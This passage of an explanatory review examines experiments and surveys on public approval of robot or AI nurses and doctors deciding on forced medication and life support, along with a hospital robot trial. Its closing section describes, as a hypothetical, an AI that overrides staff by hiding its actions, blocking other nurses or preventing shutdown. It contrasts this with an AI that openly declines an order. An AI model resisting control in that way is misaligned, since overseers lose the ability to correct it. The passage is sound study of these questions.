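Some of these figures come from a scale that the researchers changed after seeing the data. On the six planned statements, the procedure made no significant difference to approval. The researchers then found that answers to one statement, that the doctor did what was best for the patient, did not fit with the others. They could not explain why, but removed the statement because it added only noise to the score. With the remaining five, the procedure made a significant difference (p = 0.02). The robot's overall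 penalty was significant on both versions of the scale, so it is the more reliable finding.

Study 4 cannot show whether the patient's request made the robot more acceptable, because every patient in it asks to die and every doctor does as the patient asks. The researchers adapted the scenarios from a 2020 study by Rodríguez-Arias and colleagues. According to the blog post *What counts as killing and what as letting die?*, half of the people in that study read about a doctor who acted against the patient's wishes. Keeping that version could have shown whether the robot's penalty depends on the patient's consent. Comparing Study 4 with the coma experiments is a poor substitute, since the patient in Study 4 is also older, terminally ill and in distress.

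### Pooling the experiments

Laakasuo and colleagues combined all the experiments except Study 6 in an internal meta-analysis, measuring approval in standard deviations, a unit based on how widely opinions vary. Approval of decisions to end a patient's life was 0.24 above average when only humans were involved and 0.08 below average when an AI was involved. Approval of decisions to keep life support on was slightly higher with AI involvement (0.08 above average) than with only humans (0.06 below). The life support result is odd because people did not significantly prefer the AI for that decision in any single experiment, and in Study 5 they preferred the human.

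A second pooled analysis, based on who made the final decision, fits the experiments better. If the researchers coded the decisions in the usual way, approval was about 0.18 standard deviations lower for the robot than for a human doctor when life support was kept on, and 0.32 lower when the patient's life was ended. An AI supervisor lowered approval by a further 0.13 compared with a human one. The researchers included whether euthanasia was active or passive in this analysis, but not how that interacted with the type of doctor, so the analysis provides no support for the claim that the gap disappears for active euthanasia.

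### Comparison with forced medication

The robot nurse lost approval for forcing medicine on a patient, the less popular choice, but the robot doctor in Studies 1a and 1b lost approval for turning the ventilator off, the more popular one. Laakasuo and colleagues point out this reversal, which rules out the simple idea that people are harder on a machine when it takes the worse of two options. The researchers return to that idea when they discuss Study 3, but people had no overall preference between the two decisions in that study or in Study 5. The press release reports a general preference for turning life support off, but this was clear only in Studies 1a and 1b.

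The researchers suggest that violated autonomy connects the findings. Forced medication plainly overrides the patient's will. It is much less clear that turning off Andy's ventilator does, because nobody knows what he wanted. The paper is inconsistent on this point. The researchers write in the introduction to Study 5 that these decisions involve no clear violation of autonomy, but in the general discussion they take the robot's penalty as a sign of a violation. This reasoning is circular, because the violation was supposed to explain the penalty.

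Patient autonomy can't fully explain these results. The patient in Study 4 gets what he asked for in every version, and people still approved less of the robot. In Study 5, a doctor's competence affected which decision lowered approval of the robot, even though competence has no bearing on what Andy would have wanted. Autonomy may still make some difference, as the forced-medication results suggest. In the press release, Laakasuo calls patient autonomy key to the use of AI in healthcare, but these eight experiments can't support a claim that strong.

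Another possible explanation is that people object more when a machine acts. Forcing medicine on someone and turning off a ventilator are actions, while respecting a refusal and leaving a ventilator on are not. This explanation fits the nursing experiments and Studies 1a and 1b well, and it does not depend on guessing Andy's wishes.

It fails in Study 4, where the robot was penalised for an omission, never starting the respirator, and had its smallest penalty for removing one. It also fails in Study 5, where the competent robot lost approval for leaving the ventilator on but hardly any for turning it off. People can also judge robots and humans differently when there is no choice between acting and not acting. In *Innocence over utilitarianism*, Sundvall, Drosinou and colleagues (2023) used a sea-rescue story in which doing nothing was not an option. Participants approved less of a robot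 than of a human lifeguard for saving two people who had caused an accident instead of one innocent victim.

A new version of Andy's story could test both explanations at once. Laakasuo and colleagues suggest that future stories include the patient's own earlier instructions or the family's consent. Andy could have left written instructions for such a case, asking for the ventilator to be turned off in half the versions and left on in the other half. Where he had asked for it to be turned off, a robot would have to act to respect his wishes and would violate them by doing nothing.

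## Other experiments, surveys and robots in use

### An independent test of the robot nurse

The closest independent test of the Finnish result is an experiment published in 2023 by psychologists in Portugal, who rewrote the story of the nurse Lena. Lena is again a nurse or a nursing robot in 2035, but the patient is now a woman at home with a physical illness and no cognitive problems. She refuses her medicine because it is unpleasant. Lena explains either what the patient would gain by taking it or what she would lose by not taking it. Lena then either respects the refusal or says that the patient will have to take the medicine. The team recruited volunteers, most of them in Brazil and Portugal, through social networks and acquaintances, and analysed the answers of 524 people.

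Participants did not approve less of the robot than of the human for overriding the patient, although the team had predicted this in a preregistered plan. The published averages imply that both scored about 4.5 for overriding the refusal, with a margin of error of roughly 0.25 points on the difference. Most of the penalties in the Finnish nursing experiments were between 0.6 and 1 point, so this experiment would probably have detected one of that size.

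| Average rating, from 1 to 7 | Human | Robot | Respects refusal | Overrides refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moral approval | No significant difference | No significant difference | 5.16 | 4.54 |
| Warmth | 4.28 | 3.98 | 4.88 | 3.39 |
| Competence | No significant difference | No significant difference | 4.83 | 5.14 |
| Trustworthiness | No significant difference | No significant difference | 5.11 | 5.37 |
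| Moral responsibility | 4.44 | 3.30 | No significant difference | No significant difference |

Any of several differences between the two stories could explain the missing penalty. The Portuguese Lena never touches the patient, who could still ignore her. She also gives a reason, which the care-home residents had thought a robot could not do. In every version she follows instructions from an AI system, so even the human nurse may have seemed partly automated. The approval score also averages 16 statements, like the longer scale on which the interaction in the first Finnish experiment was no longer significant.

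In their 2025 paper, Laakasuo and colleagues cite this experiment as evidence that people accept a robot's medical decisions more when it respects the patient's will. That is correct, but the same was true of the human nurse, so the experiment supports a general preference for respecting refusals and does not support the asymmetry effect.

In the other ratings, approval of a decision was a poor guide to trust. Participants thought a nurse who overrode the patient was colder and less justified, but also more competent and somewhat more trustworthy. The nurse seemed more trustworthy only when Lena had stressed the medicine's benefits.

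People's judgements of the human and the robot differed most on responsibility. This supports the finding, which the University of Helsinki publicised without figures, that people held the human nurse more responsible than the robot. According to the Portuguese team's summary of the Finnish work, readers held the human more responsible whichever decision the nurse made, a detail missing from the published paper.

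### What people would let a care robot do

Both versions of Lena have only two choices, but a real nurse has many others. In a survey published in 2020, two researchers asked 223 people in the United States about a robot whose patient, Annie, refuses medicine that would prevent an illness. They described eight illnesses, from very mild ones to acute schizophrenia, and listed 12 things the robot might do. Some, such as telling her doctor, intruded on Annie's privacy, and others, such as restraining her, intruded on her autonomy.

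Respondents agreed that the robot could always ask again and should never restrain Annie, whatever the illness. For the three most severe illnesses, they also agreed that it could inform her doctor or someone she trusted. They considered it unacceptable for the robot to do nothing if Annie would otherwise develop acute schizophrenia. They disagreed about milder restrictions of her freedom when the illness was severe. The answers show that people who reject force do not necessarily want a robot to accept a refusal and leave. The researchers did not ask about a human nurse, so the survey cannot show whether people hold robots to a stricter standard.

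In *Expectations towards the Morality of Robots*, Wasielewska (2021) asked 40 Polish students about a care robot that hits one street attacker and pushes another to save an old man's medicine. Most thought the robot had done the right thing, often because it was defending itself and the man it cared for. A belief that robots should never use force therefore seems too simple an explanation for the Finnish results, though the sample was small.

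An online poll comes closer to separating respect for autonomy from inaction, because the robot has to act to respect the person's wishes. In Robohub's *Should a care robot bring an alcoholic a drink?* (2015), the Open Roboethics Initiative, a think tank, reported 325 responses to two cases. Emma, a 68-year-old alcoholic, tells her care robot to bring her a drink against her doctor's advice. Jack, who is severely obese and has had a stroke, asks his robot for junk food.

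More than three quarters of respondents said the robot should obey at least some of the time if the patient owned it, but fewer than half said so if someone else owned it. Almost half of those who said a patient's own robot should always obey also said a robot owned by someone else never should. Yet when asked directly whether ownership should matter, respondents split evenly.

The poll's respondents were volunteers and it included no human carer for comparison, but the effect of ownership was large. This suggests that people were judging who has authority over the robot as well as what the patient wants. In a hospital, which would normally own the robot, support for following a patient's instructions might be much weaker than in a private home.

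### Whether the problem is a missing mind

Bigman and Gray's explanation is that machines seem to lack a full mind. This is simpler than a list of such circumstances, and it draws on a wider theory that people recognise a wrong when an agent with a mind harms a victim who can suffer.

In a 2021 experiment by Stuart and Kneer, people judged a robot more harshly than a human for unknowingly polluting groundwater, even though no harm followed. Stuart and Kneer also pointed to perceived minds as an explanation. Laakasuo and colleagues again reply that, if this were right, approval should fall for every machine decision. But the experiment had no version in which the robot causes no pollution, so it cannot show whether people object to all the robot's decisions or only to this one.

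The reply works only if people think a mind matters equally for every decision. They may instead believe that a nurse has to understand fear and pain before forcing medicine on someone, but not before leaving a patient alone. A robot's lack of a mind would then lower people's approval of it only when it used force, which is the pattern the Finnish group found. The care-home residents' complaints about a cold machine also fit this explanation.

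In the first nursing experiment, Laakasuo and colleagues asked readers how far they thought the nurse could think and feel, but did not publish the answers. These could help test Bigman and Gray's explanation, which would gain support if readers who saw more of a mind in the robot penalised it less for using force. An experiment that varied the robot's mental abilities would be a better test, but the researchers acknowledge that they have not done one.

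In their 2025 paper, Laakasuo and colleagues propose a different test, but they seem to predict the wrong direction for its result. Some people readily see faces and patterns where there are none, and may therefore see minds in robots. Laakasuo and colleagues write that if Bigman and Gray were right, such people should show a stronger asymmetry effect. But if people approve of the robot less because it lacks a mind, those who think it has one should penalise it less.

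By the end of that paper, the researchers soften their position, saying it would be surprising if the two effects were entirely unrelated. This view is easier to defend than their original reply. The Portuguese result is hard for both sides to explain, since participants did not approve less of the robot for either decision.

### Drones that disobey orders

In a military experiment by Bertram Malle and colleagues (2019), participants read about a human pilot or an AI drone ordered to launch a missile that could harm innocent bystanders. According to Laakasuo and colleagues' summary of the results, people blamed the AI less than the pilot for disobeying. They blamed the pilot more for disobeying than for obeying, but blamed the AI equally for either. Malle's explanation is that a pilot belongs to a chain of command, so breaking it is an offence in itself, while people see a machine as less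 bound by it.

In the nursing paper, Laakasuo and colleagues say in one place that their experiment with an AI physician agrees with Malle's findings, and in another that it shows the opposite effect. Both statements are partly right. In both experiments, people seem to have judged a disobedient machine more leniently than a disobedient human, but refusing the order brought the pilot more blame and the nurse more approval.

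Blame and approval are also different measures. The Portuguese participants held the robot much less responsible than the human, even though they approved of their decisions about equally. People may likewise blame a drone less than a pilot for disobeying because they do not think a machine can be blamed much, even if they do not think the drone's disobedience was any better.

### Human advisers and human control

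All these results concern imagined machines, and most come from people with nothing at stake. Research on AI advice is closer to how hospitals might use the technology. *People are skeptical of AI's role in moral decision-making, study finds* (Shryock, 2025) describes work at the University of Kent on AI systems that advise people about ethical dilemmas. Participants preferred human advisers even when the advice was identical. Even those who agreed with the AI's advice expected to disagree with it in future.

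This looks more like the general reluctance that Bigman and Gray describe than an objection to particular decisions. But the content of the advice had some effect, since people were especially sceptical of an AI that recommended whatever was best for most people. The research did not measure whether patients would accept a treatment, and people are free to ignore advice.

In a 2022 study that Laakasuo and colleagues cite, researchers interviewed 30 physicians. The physicians were unwilling to accept an AI's decisions without understanding the reasons, and they thought a physician should have the last say. They would leave administrative and more automated tasks to the AI and do the serious clinical work themselves.

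A human also stayed in control in a trial with real patients. Nettleton, Brown and colleagues (2024), in *Välkky's voyage on to a hospital ward*, followed Välkky, a humanoid care robot, on a neurological ward in Helsinki in 2023. A nurse sat in a special chair, saw through the robot's cameras with a virtual-reality headset and steered it with joysticks. Because the nurse decided what Välkky did, the trial provides some evidence about how people react to a robot's presence but very little about whether they would accept its decisions.

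At first, the nurses hoped the robot would take over physically heavy and repetitive work, such as measuring blood pressure. After training, one nurse operator said there was "nothing especially we can do with it". Weak internet connections slowed or stopped the robot, training took far longer than managers had expected, and the headset made most of the nurses nauseous. Engineers from the British start-up behind Välkky fixed some of these problems quickly, and according to Nettleton and colleagues the nurses' commitment to the project recovered.

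Patients often chatted to Välkky and teased it, and one recommended her book to it. Another asked whether it could give medication, and if not, whether it could learn. But the researchers did not measure patients' acceptance. Six patients agreed to be interviewed, but only one was, because the others became more ill, went home or had medical procedures.

The one patient, a man in his eighties, welcomed any task that would help the nurses but said he would find it "repulsive" to have Välkky feed him. He became less certain when he considered that a nurse would be operating it, because he could talk to the nurse while being fed. Like the care-home residents, he wanted a person to talk to, and an operator might meet that need even from outside the room.

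### Robots and the shortage of nurses

The University of Helsinki says in its press release on the nursing paper that the results indicate machines cannot fully solve the global nursing shortage, because people still want human carers. The paper does not draw that conclusion, and a person who condemns forced medication by a robot may still be happy for the same robot to bring meals.

The claim that machines cannot *fully* solve the shortage is modest and may well be true. Välkky supports it for a different reason. The robot could do very little, and it needed a nurse to steer it, so it occupied staff instead of replacing them. But these were the limits of one prototype in 2023, and they do not show what later or more independent robots can do.

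Nurses in the trial doubted that a robot could comfort a patient or feed someone who had trouble swallowing, but they were more willing to hand over routine measurements. When the researchers asked about changing a catheter, one nurse found the idea of a robot doing it frightening, while another thought some patients might prefer a robot for something so intimate. Preferences seem to depend on the task, and a robot that did only the tasks people were willing to give it could still relieve some of the shortage.

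None of the studies asked people to choose between a robot and the long wait, or lack of any help, that they might face on an understaffed ward. In the experiments, the alternative to a robot nurse was an equally available human one. A ward manager in the Välkky trial called colleagues' fears of losing their jobs to the robot "laughable" because the hospital was so short of staff. To test the press release's claim, researchers would need to ask patients, for several kinds of care, whether they would rather have a robot now or a nurse in an hour.

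### Refusing an order and resisting control

Laakasuo and colleagues also suggest that alignment, the effort to design AI that behaves in accordance with human values, may depend less on whether an AI follows human orders than on whether it can sometimes disregard them in favour of moral principles. Jorgenson, Willems and colleagues (2024) point out that people who try to build ethical judgment into robots tend to assume that the public sees robots and humans as ethically equivalent. The Finnish experiments give designers a reason to check that assumption before they apply the rules for human nurses to robots.

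But a robot nurse can disregard an order in two very different ways. It can refuse to take part, by declining to force the medicine on the patient, telling the physician and leaving the physician free to send someone else. Or it can resist human control, by hiding what it has done, blocking another nurse from giving the medicine or preventing staff from switching it off. If the robot is wrong, people can still correct it when it has only refused to take part, but they may not be able to when it resists control.

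The Finnish story ends with the refusal in most versions, so readers do not learn whether the physician hears of it or can overrule it. Their approval is evidence at most for the first kind of disobedience. That evidence is limited because the story gives the robot good reason to think the medicine is unnecessary. The drone experiment is similarly limited because the machine disobeys by holding back a strike that could harm bystanders. Neither experiment tested what people think of a machine that wrongly overrules a human, or of one that will not let a human intervene.

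In one of Wasielewska's stories, a robot surgeon is performing a complicated heart operation when the head of the hospital orders it to stop and hand over to a young human surgeon. The robot knows it would do the job faster and better, but it withdraws. Most of the 40 students thought it was right to withdraw. Their usual reasons were that a robot should obey a human or its supervisor, and that the head of the hospital must have had good grounds. Some said they had assumed the patient's life was not at risk.

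The students did not judge a case in which the robot kept operating, so they might have accepted that too. Still, their answers are compatible with approving of the disobedient nurse. Someone can want a robot that declines to force medicine on a patient and also want it to step back when a responsible human tells it to. Such a robot would respect the patient's refusal without having general permission to override the hospital staff's judgment.

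The alignment claim does not address a difficulty raised by the poll about Emma and Jack. When a patient wants one thing and a doctor advises another, the robot has to disregard one of them. Many respondents based their answer on who owned the robot, and others put the patient's health first. Some wanted a compromise, such as a robot that refuses once or twice and then obeys, or one that the patient and doctor program together. The respondents did not agree on whose orders count, which designers have to decide before they can decide when a robot should disregard an order.
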